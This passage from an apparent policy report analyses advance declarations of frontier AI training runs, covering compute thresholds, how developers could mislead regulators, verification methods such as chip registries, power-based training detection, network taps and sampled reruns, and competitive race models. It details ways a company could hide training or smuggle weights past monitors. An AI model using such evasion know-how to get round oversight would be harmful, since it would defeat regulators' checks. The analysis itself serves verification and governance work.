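| What the four runs are | Right figure to compare with the threshold |
|---|---|
| Four stages of one model, each continuing from the last | 3 × 10^26 |
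| Four models that the company will merge into one | 3 × 10^26 |
| Four unrelated models | 0.75 × 10^26 for each |

The Commission adds up the compute from all later work on a model and includes the compute behind any models that a developer merges. The Frontier Model Forum also counts the compute behind separate models that a developer combines and then trains together. The Commission takes a similar approach in another part of the AI Act. Its May 2026 draft guidelines on high-risk systems treat AI systems with a combined purpose as one system, so that companies can't escape the rules by splitting them up, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*.

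When a company should declare a later stage depends on when it decided to run that stage, and companies sometimes decide only after seeing the results of the first. On the cluster of 100,000 chips in the earlier examples, each stage takes about 22 days, and the running total passes 10^26 on day 29. A company that planned all four stages at the outset should declare them before day 1. If it really decided on the second stage later, it should declare before that stage begins.

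With a 30-day waiting period, a company that made this decision on day 15 could not start the second stage until day 45. If it found no other use for its chips, they would sit idle for about 23 days, which would cost some $110 million at $2 per chip-hour. Honest companies would therefore have good reason to declare possible later stages from the beginning.

Adding up stages works only if the company admits that they belong together. A second rule could require it to report all its training compute over a period, whatever it calls the individual runs. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that cloud companies measure each customer's total compute use, and points out that this total is an upper limit on any single job. A customer that used 0.9 × 10^26 operations in all cannot have done a larger run in that period. If the total was 3 × 10^26, officials can ask whether the runs shared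 any parameters.

The period over which compute is totaled has to be long enough to cover a whole run. A company that used 0.9 × 10^26 operations in each of two consecutive quarters could have done one run of 1.8 × 10^26. A rolling nine-month total would cover nearly any run, since Epoch AI calculates that longer runs make poor economic sense. A company training many small models for different customers would sometimes have to explain its total, but it could do so by email without changing how it operates.

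### Dates, sites and forecasts

The start date is easy to misstate because a run has several plausible beginnings. A developer might train the full-sized model for nine days to test the cluster, keep the resulting parameters, train for another 81 days, and declare only the second period as the run. The declared start would be nine days late, and if the company left out the test, the declared compute would be 10% too low. An engineer could describe the events this way without meaning to deceive anyone. A clear rule would be that the run starts with the first operation whose results carry over into the finished model. The end date also needs a definition, because developers keep improving models after they begin to use them. It could be the day the company first uses the model for anything other than testing.

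Location is harder to misstate, but the entry may be incomplete. A cloud company can move work between its buildings, so the developer may not know every site in advance. A run can also use several clusters at once. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that if this technique improves, developers might train dangerous models across clusters that are each small enough to be permitted. If the form has space for only one cluster, a developer could fill it in truthfully without revealing the full size of the run. Companies should list every site, its owner and its number of chips, give the total, and file an amendment before using a new site.

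A capability forecast can be badly wrong without being dishonest. A company can also make a forecast look modest by choosing its conditions, for example by predicting how a model will do without web search or programming tools. Epoch AI shows that OpenAI's o3 scored much higher with tools than without them, with no extra training.

Some companies have a direct reason to forecast low. Under the AI Act, a provider above the threshold can argue that its model won't match the most advanced ones. It must support this with actual or forecast test results, and the Commission puts the burden of proof on the provider. A declaration could ask for a range of expected scores on named tests, with and without tools, and for the chance that the model reaches one of the company's own risk thresholds. As with missed start dates, officials should punish a wrong forecast only if the company didn't believe the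 forecast when filing it.

### Misleading people without lying

A run's stated purpose is the easiest entry to abuse, because almost any large run is partly research. A company could sincerely call a run "exploratory" and decide six months later to sell the model. The label can also have legal consequences, because the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

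A lot of compute could be labelled exploratory. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, and for 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, another Chinese developer, over periods ending in 2025. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. These estimates have wide margins and measure spending rather than computation. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs, so their share of computation would be smaller than their share of spending. Still, if companies could leave exploratory work of any size out of their declarations, they could easily hide a large run there.

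The remedy is for size alone to determine whether a company must declare a run. The company could still describe the run's purpose, but the description wouldn't exempt it from declaring. Officials would learn more by asking concrete questions, such as which tasks the model will practise during reinforcement learning and who will have access to it after training.

A declaration can be true and still leave out models meant for internal use. A company that plans to train three models and keep two for its own researchers can truthfully say, "We plan to release one new model this year." *Beyond Training* (2026) describes the AI Act's exceptions for internal use as a further difficulty for compute thresholds. Even the broad counting method that Erben and colleagues recommend, which includes compute by default, refers to "deployed models". A rule for advance declarations should take effect when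 a company plans to train a model, however it intends to use that model.

The Frontier Model Forum would let a company report only what it judges to be the best variant of each base model every six months, since testing all of them would be expensive. A variant trained on biology could then go unreported because it is worse overall, even if it is more dangerous in the one field that worries the government. Listing every variant in a single line, with full details only for the best, would take little effort and prevent this omission.

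A wide range can hide a run just as well. A company that declares a run of "between 10^25 and 10^27 operations" has told officials almost nothing. At the prices used earlier, the low end would cost about $14 million and the high end $1.4 billion. Companies need some room in a yearly outline, but a rule could limit the top of the range to twice the bottom. The Commission's margin allows almost as much, since 30% either side of an estimate spans a factor of about 1.9. A company with two very different plans could list both as alternatives.

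A company could also hide its real plan in a long list of alternatives, but its computing capacity limits how many of them are possible. In a year, the cluster of 100,000 chips can perform about 1.26 × 10^27 operations at 40% utilisation, enough for four runs of 3.1 × 10^26. If a company with no other cluster lists ten such runs, at least six can't happen that year, and the rule should require it to say which runs exclude one another. Texas already asks for something similar from data centre developers that file duplicate requests for power.

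These rules would leave some vagueness. Officials could pressure the vaguest companies by comparing filings, as Belfield suggests when he contrasts companies that share clear and precise information with those that share little. But comparison only works if several companies have similar plans, and few companies train models of this size.

### Is compute still worth declaring?

Even an honestly reported compute figure may be a weaker guide to what a model can do than it used to be. When European legislators drafted the AI Act, pretraining took 90–99% of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI, and more of it reliably produced a better model. Reinforcement learning has changed this. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably built on top of it. The score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on a set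 of hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI guesses that the extra training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, though some of the gain came from letting o1 reason for longer before it answered.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a cleaner example because it compares the same model at different points in its training. Reinforcement learning raised its score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%, using a fifth as much compute as pretraining. A model can therefore improve greatly with only a small increase in total compute.

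In 2025 Epoch AI reported that compute for reinforcement learning was growing roughly tenfold every three to five months, compared with four to five times a year for pretraining. At those rates, reinforcement learning would go from using a tenth as much compute as pretraining to using the same amount in roughly four to seven months. Growth that fast can't continue for long because companies would run out of chips, but it was fast enough to make a threshold based on older models out of date.

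A company can make a finished model more capable by letting it reason for longer during inference, the computation a model does when people use it. No declaration of training compute will show this. *Beyond Training*, published in September 2026, finds that none of the threshold rules it compares imposes any duty related to inference.

Better methods also reduce the compute developers need. Denain and Wu note that a company that learns what works from the leaders could reproduce their results for a fraction of the original cost. If the compute needed for a given level of capability halved every year, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 2.5 × 10^25 in two years, well below the American threshold.

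Defenders of thresholds accept most of this. Epoch AI itself replies that companies allocate compute before training, that others can audit compute use afterwards, and that compute is comparable across companies. It also expects that the most capable models will still be those trained with the most compute. Erben and colleagues would use thresholds only to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and argue that every other measure available before deployment does worse. *Beyond Training* also accepts compute as a first screen.

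The defence is convincing when officials only want to know which companies to question, because a compute budget exists before training, when there is no model to test. It is much less convincing for a treaty that relies on compute limits to prevent dangerous models. Training thresholds will work only if models below them remain harmless and if advanced models need large, monitored clusters, as *The Closing Window* explains, but either condition could stop being true.

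A separate threshold for compute used after pretraining would make reinforcement learning harder to leave out of a declaration. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Only four specify thresholds, and two of those treat post-training compute separately. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would cap it at 10^23 operations, a tenth of the treaty's limit for a whole model. In the same proportion, an American threshold of 10^26 operations would be paired with a post-training threshold of 10^25. The company in the first example would then have to declare its 0.5 × 10^26 operations of reinforcement learning, however it counted the rest of its compute.

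A declaration that lists pretraining, reinforcement learning and synthetic data separately would also stay useful longer than one that gives only a total. If researchers later found that reinforcement learning added five times as much capability per operation, officials could recalculate the old figures without asking companies to file again.

### From hardest to easiest

This ranking reflects a judgement of how easily an outsider could show that an entry was wrong. It assumes a large run on one or a few big clusters. If developers learn to train well across many small sites, location would move down the table.

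| Field | Likeliest way to mislead | Could it be innocent? | Rule that narrows the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Location (hardest) | Naming one site of several | Yes, if a cloud company moves the work | List every site and the combined number of chips |
| 2. Dates | Calling the first days of training a test | Often | Start the clock at the first operation that carries over into the finished model |
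| 3. Compute | Choosing a narrow counting rule | Often, if the law is vague | Count by default, list each part separately, state the number format |
| 4. Number of runs | Splitting one run, or listing many that won't happen | Sometimes, when later stages depend on early results | Add up stages of one model, report a nine-month total, mark alternatives |
| 5. Expected capability | Forecasting under modest test conditions | Very often | Named tests, with and without tools, and a stated range |
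| 6. Purpose (easiest) | Calling the run exploratory or internal | Often, because plans change | Let size alone decide whether the company must declare |

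## How could outsiders check a declaration?

Outsiders can check a company's preparations for a training run, and later whether the run matched its declaration, but not the plan itself, which the company may change in good faith. If inspectors find 100,000 chips and enough electricity at the declared site, they know the run is possible. On the declared start date they can check whether it has begun, and after it ends they can compare its size with the declared figure.

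Inspectors could start counting chips and interviewing staff soon if a law or treaty gave them access. Instruments that detect training from a chip's power use did well in several tests in 2026, but none of them involved a full training cluster.

### Four jobs and six layers

Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking the declared uses of large-scale computing and ruling out undeclared ones. In practice that means four jobs:

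- checking that developers produced their models in the way they declared
- checking that the models, data and code follow the rules, for example that the training data contains no prohibited biological sequences
- accounting for all large-scale computing on known clusters
- making sure that nobody has a hidden cluster

A company determined to cheat will choose the method inspectors are least likely to catch. If inspectors would catch 95% of false compute figures but only 10% of hidden clusters, the company will hide a cluster rather than report a false figure.

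Baker and colleagues describe six sets of methods, which they call layers. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, taps on the network that connects them, and sensors that measure physical quantities such as power. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. Each layer could in principle do all four jobs, so the system could still work if one layer failed.

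One study, based on a literature review and 18 expert interviews, concluded that cheaters could probably evade the technical layers of verification until research had progressed much further. The human layers need less preparation, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

### Before the run: chips, power and buildings

Acquiring chips is the most useful preparation to track, because few factories can make them and a large run needs thousands. *Part III* of a series on secure AI hardware (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes an international registry of chip factories, chips and data centres. Factories would record each chip's serial number, and owners would report where each chip was. Inspectors would then visit data centres and ask to see a random sample of the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*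 (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that inspectors also install cameras to check that no chips leave. Scher and Thiergart think such inspections could begin immediately if governments granted access.

Suppose a company has moved 10,000 of its 100,000 registered chips to a secret site. Inspectors who check 50 serial numbers at random have a 99.5% chance of picking at least one missing chip. If only 1,000 chips are gone, the chance falls to about 40%, and inspectors would need to check about 300 serial numbers to raise it to 95%.

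A small loss of chips matters more when the threshold is lower. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s would need about 290 days to perform 10^26 operations, and 1,000 would need almost eight years. But those 1,000 chips could reach the European threshold of 10^25 in about 290 days.

Chips could also help prove where they are. A server sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second means the chip is less than 150 kilometres away. This would disclose only its general location, and inspectors wouldn't have to enter the building. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could send the signed reply from somewhere else, and Scher and Thiergart think chips probably need better protection against this.

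Electricity gives a rougher estimate of capacity. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts, and the rest of the servers and the cooling might double that. A contract for 140 megawatts would therefore match the declared cluster, while one for 300 could power a second. Companies sign these contracts long before a run, but a contract shows only the most power a site could draw. The Texas grid's operator found that data centres may use half of what they request.

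Satellite images show construction, cooling equipment and electrical substations, and a series of images shows roughly when a site was finished. An analyst can estimate the site's maximum power from the cooling equipment, but can't see which chips are inside. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to their six layers because the images are less robust, but analysts can use them without the company's cooperation.

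None of this evidence shows what the company will do with its capacity, because switching from serving customers to training changes neither the building nor the power contract. A company can pass all these checks if it announces a run it doesn't plan to carry out but wanted the cluster anyway, or if it says the cluster is for customers and then trains a model on it.

### Recognising training from electricity

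The electricity that chips draw gives a clue to whether they are training a model or serving customers. In each step of training, a chip runs the model on some data, works backwards to calculate how to adjust the parameters, and then updates them. A chip serving customers only runs the model. The update causes a brief dip in the chip's current. In a large cluster, the chips also pause together to exchange results, so the whole site's power rises and falls about once a second.

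In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use, but several tests have since provided some.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests a way to detect training from readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as power, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari made 1,404 recordings on nine types of chip, and over five rounds they alternated between disguising training and improving their detector. The detector classified 98.2% of the work correctly and mistook about 3% of other work for training. On the hardest disguises, accuracy fell to between 43% and 87%. A company could share these readings without exposing its training data or parameters. But the readings pass through software that the company controls, so unless the hardware prevents tampering,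 the company could replay readings from innocent work.

A verifier can avoid that problem by clamping its own probe around a chip's power cables. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) did this with one H200, a newer Nvidia chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of activity. Their detector told training, serving and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy.

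The researchers then tried four ways of disguising training as ordinary serving. The most effective mixed small updates to a few parameters into long stretches of serving. The detector caught this only 48–88% of the time without earlier examples of the disguise, but at least 98% of the time after the researchers added a rule to detect the dip. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69%, so a company hiding a run would need more time or more chips.

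In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) reversed the approach by recording permitted work on an H200 GPU and flagging anything that looked different, so the monitor needed no examples of cheating. It caught all 188 periods of training hidden within work for customers, typically after three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The model had 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

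The monitor depends on a reference recording that has not been tampered with. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm level, the monitor stopped detecting one kind of hidden training altogether. It showed no sign of a fault and still flagged training that nobody had tried to hide. A verifier would therefore have to control what the chip does during the recording.

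False alarms would also be a problem at scale. At one per chip every 8.8 hours, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 an hour. The verifier would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for alarms from many chips at once, as a real run would produce.

A single power meter for the whole site would be simpler. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested the idea on simulated data. With a 1% false-alarm rate, their method found at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings. The best disguise varied the amount of work in each step and hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way.

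In small experiments, training with that disguise needed 93–267% more computation to get the same result. If that held for a large model, a 90-day run would take 174 to 330 days. But a real data centre may behave differently from the simulation, and other work with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm.

### Measuring how much computing took place

Recognising training is easier than measuring how much took place. The energy needed for one operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage. A company can therefore run its declared work more efficiently than the verifier expects and use the saved energy for hidden work, without changing its total energy use.

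In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured how much room this leaves on Nvidia's older A100 chips. They expressed hidden work as a share of everything the machine could do at full speed in the declared number format. The example cluster could do 7.8 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, so if the same shares applied to it, the results would be:

| What the verifier has | Share that could be hidden | Hidden operations in the example |
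|---|---|---|
| Power readings only, worst case | 1.16 | 9.0 × 10^26 |
| Power readings only, against a disguise they constructed | At least 0.41 | At least 3.2 × 10^26 |
| Power readings with the tightest extra restrictions | 0.059 | 4.6 × 10^25 |

The first share is above 1 because hidden work could use a faster number format. With power readings alone, a company could hide a second run as large as the one it declared. Even under the tightest restrictions, which include letting the verifier re-run declared work, it could hide more than four times the European threshold. Outsiders can therefore use power meters to find out when training starts and stops, but the meters are a poor check on the compute figure.

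### Records kept by the chips

In the most revealing method, the chips would keep their own records. In the design Baker and colleagues describe, a feature called secure boot would let a chip run only approved system software, which would log the model, code and data that the chip used. The chip would sign the log with a secret key. A program that both sides had approved would then check the log inside protected hardware and report to the verifier only whether the work followed the rules.

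If nobody could switch off the logging, these records would show what the chip did and that it did nothing else. They would also protect the company's secrets, as long as the hardware was secure. The UK's AI Security Institute has run a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, using protected hardware for confidential safety tests.

Current chips probably aren't secure enough for a treaty between rivals. Baker and colleagues note that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security rating. Manufacturers usually can't repair such flaws in chips they have already sold. Replacing four million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre chips that Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost about $120 billion. Chip records are therefore more likely to arrive with new generations of chips.

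New chips would also need checking for sabotage. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one in every 1,000 security devices thoroughly before delivery. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, this testing would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of those.

### Taps on the network

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose monitoring the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. A device on the cables computes hashes of the traffic, which are short fingerprints that don't reveal the data. The verifier keeps these hashes while the company stores the data itself. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the company must hand over the matching data to a secure facility, where staff check whether the declared work produces it.

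If the company has misreported one record in 1,000, then 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. The company reveals no secrets beyond the chosen records, which only the secure facility handles.

The taps are meant to stop a company from getting the results of secret training out of the building. They wouldn't directly detect the training or stop staff from using the model inside. A company could also get some data past them. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that it could hide about a tenth of a bit in each token that a model sends to customers. At that rate, a company with 200,000 chips serving at full speed could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

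They haven't yet tested the design in hardware, but they estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. A more ambitious device would sit beside each chip and could save snapshots of its memory. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

### Doing part of the run again

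A verifier can test whether a declared run took place by repeating randomly chosen parts of it. During training, the company saves snapshots of the model at regular intervals and records which data it used between them. It also gives the verifier a hash of each snapshot, so that the verifier can detect any later change. The verifier then chooses some intervals, repeats the computation from the snapshot at the start of each, and checks whether it reaches the next snapshot.

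A repeated computation will rarely match the original exactly, because chips round numbers and small differences in the order of calculations change the rounding. *OVIG* (2026) explains that this makes exact repetition difficult on systems designed for speed. In the method of *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the checker compares hashes to make sure nobody has altered the records, then accepts small numerical differences in the repeated computation. Several machines can share the work by checking different intervals separately.

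Suppose the company saves a snapshot every hour of the 90-day run, which makes 2,160 intervals, and has falsified 5% of them. If the verifier reruns 60 randomly chosen intervals, it has a 95% chance of including at least one false one. These reruns would take six million chip-hours, or 2.8% of the original run, and cost about $12 million at $2 per chip-hour. A separate cluster of 5,000 chips would need 50 days. Shorter intervals would reduce this cost but require more storage. One snapshot of a model with a trillion parameters might take up 14 terabytes, so hourly snapshots would already need about 30 petabytes.

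Repeating the work exposes the company's most valuable secrets, since the model, data and code have to enter the second cluster. Both sides would have to trust that cluster's security, which Scher and Thiergart say would be hard for rival states. Cryptographic proofs could confirm a computation without revealing the data, but *OVIG* reports that they still require too much computation for routine use on large models. A company might also construct false snapshots that pass the basic test, so verifiers would need further tests to detect them.

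Repeating samples also helps verifiers look for undeclared work on the same cluster. The example cluster has 216 million chip-hours available in 90 days. Suppose the company says its run used all of them at 40% utilisation, but the verifier achieves 50% with the same code. At that speed, the run would have needed only 173 million chip-hours, leaving 43 million, enough for another 7.8 × 10^25 operations. This gap is a good reason to ask for the maintenance records, but it doesn't prove cheating, because very large clusters lose time to breakdowns and slow connections.

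The table compares the methods. Except for the network devices, the waiting times are rough judgements.

| Method | What it can show | Secrets at risk | State in late 2026 | Likely wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and inspections | Capacity and location | Number and place of chips | Usable with access | Months for inspections, longer for a full registry |
| Power sensors | When training takes place | Kind of work, possibly the model's design | Tests on small numbers of chips, and simulations | A few years |
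| Chip records | Model, code and data used | Few if the chips are secure | Limited versions with doubtful security | Many years |
| Network taps | Whether traffic fits the declared work | Records chosen for checking | Design without tested hardware | Months for a demonstration, about two years for the stronger device |
| Repeating samples | Whether the declared computation took place | Model, data and code | Research methods, with no cluster that rivals both trust | Several years |

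### People who can see the plans

An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company with nearly the same access as an employee, can look for evidence of the company's intentions, which no sensor can detect. Before a run, the evaluator can compare the declaration with the company's budgets, cluster schedules and internal messages. If the company tells the government it will start a run in April but has budgeted the same chips for customers until August, the evaluator can ask why.

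METR spent weeks inside Anthropic, which showed that a company will accept such outsiders. But an evaluator who depends on the company for every document may hesitate to accuse it. A law that set the evaluator's access and term would reduce this problem.

Auditors usually check a declaration later, when they can see whether its dates agree with electricity bills, chip leases and the cluster's job records. Getting some of these records from suppliers helps, because a company that falsified its own records would also need its landlord and power company to falsify theirs.

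Interviewers can ask engineers the same questions separately, such as what they worked on in May and which cluster they used, and look for contradictions. Baker and colleagues regard interviews as fairly simple and well tested in other fields, but the value of interviews depends on how well the people involved can lie.

Whistleblowers can reveal a run that no inspector knows to look for. If 200 people know about a hidden run and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87%. If only 20 people know, it is 18%. A large run needs engineers, data-centre technicians and managers, so a company would struggle to keep the group small. But a government that wanted to cheat could select loyal staff and threaten their families. Each person's chance of reporting would then be below 1%, and the chances would no longer be independent.

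Whistleblower protection has to include a safe way to contact the verifier as well as a law against dismissal. Baker and colleagues favour private, narrow reports, so that an employee can disclose a violation without publishing trade secrets. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective for many kinds of claim.

### One declaration and seven lies

This example uses the invented company from the two-stage schedule but leaves out its amendment. On 15 March 2027, the company declares a run that will start on 14 April and last 90 days. It says the run will use 3.1 × 10^26 operations on one cluster of 100,000 H100s, the data will contain no biological sequences, and it has no other large run planned.

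In March, inspectors check 300 serial numbers, and an embedded evaluator finds the run in the company's budget. The power contract and satellite images fit a cluster of the declared size. From 14 April to mid-July, the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. The verifier then repeats 60 of the 2,160 hours of training and adds up the chip-hours. An honest company would pass these checks, apart from some false alarms.

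Now suppose that one statement was false:

| What the company really did | Checks most likely to reveal it | Checks that would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Never intended to start | The evaluator in March; power sensors on 14 April | Chip counts, power contracts, satellite images |
| Started on 1 April | Power sensors | Chip counts, satellite images |
| Had 150,000 chips at the site | A full count by inspectors; electricity bills | Repeating samples |
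| Used 4.5 × 10^26 operations | Repeating samples; chip records | Chip counts, power contracts |
| Included biological sequences | Chip records; repeating samples, if the data was widely spread | All power measurements |
| Trained a second model on a cluster declared for customers | Power sensors on that cluster; chip-hour accounting | All checks at the first cluster |
| Trained a model on 10,000 unregistered chips elsewhere | Whistleblowers; intelligence agencies; factory records | All checks at declared sites |

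The larger compute figure would be hard to catch without rerunning samples of the training. The cluster could perform 4.5 × 10^26 operations in 90 days at about 58% utilisation, which is high but within the usual range, and the total energy might not look suspicious either. But the company couldn't simply leave out the extra steps, because the saved snapshots have to lead from the start of training to the finished model.

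How well sampling catches the biological data depends on how widely the company spread it across the run. If the data was mixed in throughout, almost any sample would contain some. If the company used it in only two of the 2,160 hours, a sample of 60 hours would have about a 5% chance of including either one. An employee who prepared the data would be a better source.

Most checks could reveal a discrepancy but not prove that the company lied. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier first ask for an explanation, then investigate one site closely or demand more intrusive checks, and ask the company to pause a cluster only if serious doubt remains.

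### Would a determined cheater simply avoid the checks?

A government could hide a training run in a data centre that nobody knows about. Scher and Thiergart agree that such sites may be hard to find, so they would track chips from the factory instead. Their proposal is convincing for chips made after a registry begins, but weaker for older chips and any that a country makes secretly at home. If a registry failed to trace 1% of four million chips as fast as H100s, the missing 40,000 could perform 10^26 operations in about 72 days. Each year of delay in starting the registry adds to the stock of older chips that inspectors would have to trace.

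Splitting a run across several sites, known as distributed training, makes it easier to hide. Twenty ordinary-looking sites with 5,000 chips each would match the example cluster, if the developer could coordinate them efficiently. Scher and Thiergart accept that inspectors might have to monitor quite small data centres. They also suggest limiting how fast data can move in and out of a group of, say, 128 chips. The chips could still send text to customers but couldn't easily exchange the much larger updates needed for training.

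Chips need to send far less data to run a model than to train one, as a rough calculation shows. If each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second, 128 chips need to send less than one megabyte of text a second. At one megabyte a second, sending one full set of updates for a trillion-parameter model, about two terabytes, would take 23 days. If developers learned to compress the updates a hundredfold, sending them would take less than six hours. Developers could also exchange updates less often. A bandwidth limit that is strict enough today may therefore need tightening as training methods improve.

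Smaller training runs are harder to check. Baker and colleagues designed their system for runs that use thousands of chips for months, and they don't claim it would reliably catch anything smaller. They also accept that no fixed limit on computing is likely to work forever. They think verification should give governments time to understand the newest AI capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. That is a reasonable aim for advance declarations, but it would not reassure a government that fears a dangerous model trained on a few hundred chips.

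## Who should receive declarations, and what harm could they do?

A developer could safely tell its home government or an independent trustee far more about a planned training run than it could publish. Competitors and foreign governments can read anything published, and could use a start date to plan a competing run or a cluster's address to plan a break-in. But a declaration that only officials see can't reassure people who distrust those officials, so the right recipient depends on the declaration's purpose.

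### Five possible recipients

| Recipient | What it could learn | What it could leak or misuse | Effect on honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Whatever the developer is willing to show everyone | Competitors and attackers read it too | Employees and suppliers can contradict a false claim, but the developer may exaggerate to impress investors |
| Home government | Everything, including security | Officials could leak plans, favour one company or put pressure on another | The government can punish lies, but the developer may understate to avoid rules or overstate to get electricity |
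| Rival government | The pace and size of the other country's programme | It could speed up its own programme or choose targets | The declarer may overstate to deter the rival or understate to calm it |
| International body | Plans from several countries, which it can compare | Spies among its staff could pass plans home | Inspections make lying riskier, but a government may help its own companies to hide runs |
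| Independent trustee | Whatever a law or contract specifies | Hackers could break in, or companies that pay the trustee could influence it | It has no favours to offer, so there is less reason to distort, but it may have no power to punish |

Governments don't always keep secrets well. In 2015 American officials disclosed that hackers had copied background-check records on 21.5 million people. Officials could also profit from what they know. If a listed developer tells a ministry that it is postponing a run, an official there could trade the company's shares before the news comes out.

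A trustee could avoid some of these problems by answering only narrow questions. A foreign government might ask whether any company in the scheme plans a run above 10^27 operations, and the trustee would answer yes or no without naming the company. The government would still have to trust the trustee, and the trustee would have to know that the declarations were true.

An international body could earn trust through its choice of staff. For a body that oversees the production of secure AI chips, Aarne and Petrie suggest that each major bloc keep a representative on site. They expect national intelligence agencies to look for violations independently and report them to the body. The same arrangement could help find undeclared training runs.

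Adding a recipient can also change what the developer tells the others. As the cheap-talk models showed, a developer that would be honest with each audience separately may lie when a competitor is listening.

### Would competitors speed up?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a competitor's safe win at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between them.

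Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team has to lower its own safety to just below s − Δ, so overtaking is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The second team therefore holds back if:

(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e

The leader chooses the highest safety level that satisfies this condition. At full enmity (e = 1), a lead of 0.8 allows a safety level of 0.8 and leaves a 20% chance of disaster. A lead of 0.3 leaves a 70% chance.

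When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the largest risks. A weak team wins only if the others are weak too, which is rare when capabilities vary widely. The model's formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
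| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

Danger is lowest in every row when developers don't know even their own capability, but real developers know a good deal about theirs, so the last two columns matter most. Also knowing the competitor's capability nearly triples the danger in the second row and reduces it in the third. Openness does the most harm relative to secrecy when μ is high, which means that skill counts for more than cutting corners.

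In this model the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. A state's chance of winning depends on its lead in c − s and on the race's decisiveness, m:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead))

The parameter m measures how much a lead, rather than luck, decides the race. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 62% of the time if m is 5 and 88% if m is 20. In a simulation with high enmity, public knowledge of capabilities was safer than private knowledge when m was below about 6, and more dangerous above it. When luck matters a lot, cutting corners does little to improve a state's chances, and a state that learns it is far behind tends to compete less. When a small lead decides the race, two states that learn they are close both take more risks.

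Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness helps most in the early stages of research and in new fields, and that secrecy may be safer near the end. It is hard to say which stage frontier AI is in. Amodei has said that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That suggests a close race, which is a reason to be cautious about telling them one another's plans. But nobody has measured m for AI, and developers can't be sure how much capability a larger run will bring.

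In both models, what competitors learn is assumed to be true. In the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev claimed that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States rushed to build its own missiles. By 1961, when the United States discovered the mistake, it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. By 1965 it had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues think an honest, credible Soviet account might have prevented this build-up.

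The paper contrasts the false boast with Sputnik, which the Soviet Union launched in October 1957 for everyone to see. The United States had given its satellite programme low priority, but then hurried and launched its first satellite about four months later. So it sped up after both a false boast and a true demonstration. The cases illustrate the theory but can't test it, because they were chosen as illustrations.

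A further problem is that developers who fall behind may take more risks. In an experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Participants made more unsafe choices when they fell behind or after their opponent had made one, and fewer when they were ahead. By contrast, in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a state that knows it is far behind may give up. The experimental findings came from exploratory analyses of a simple game, so they are only a modest reason to expect the same from companies.

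### When competitors need to know

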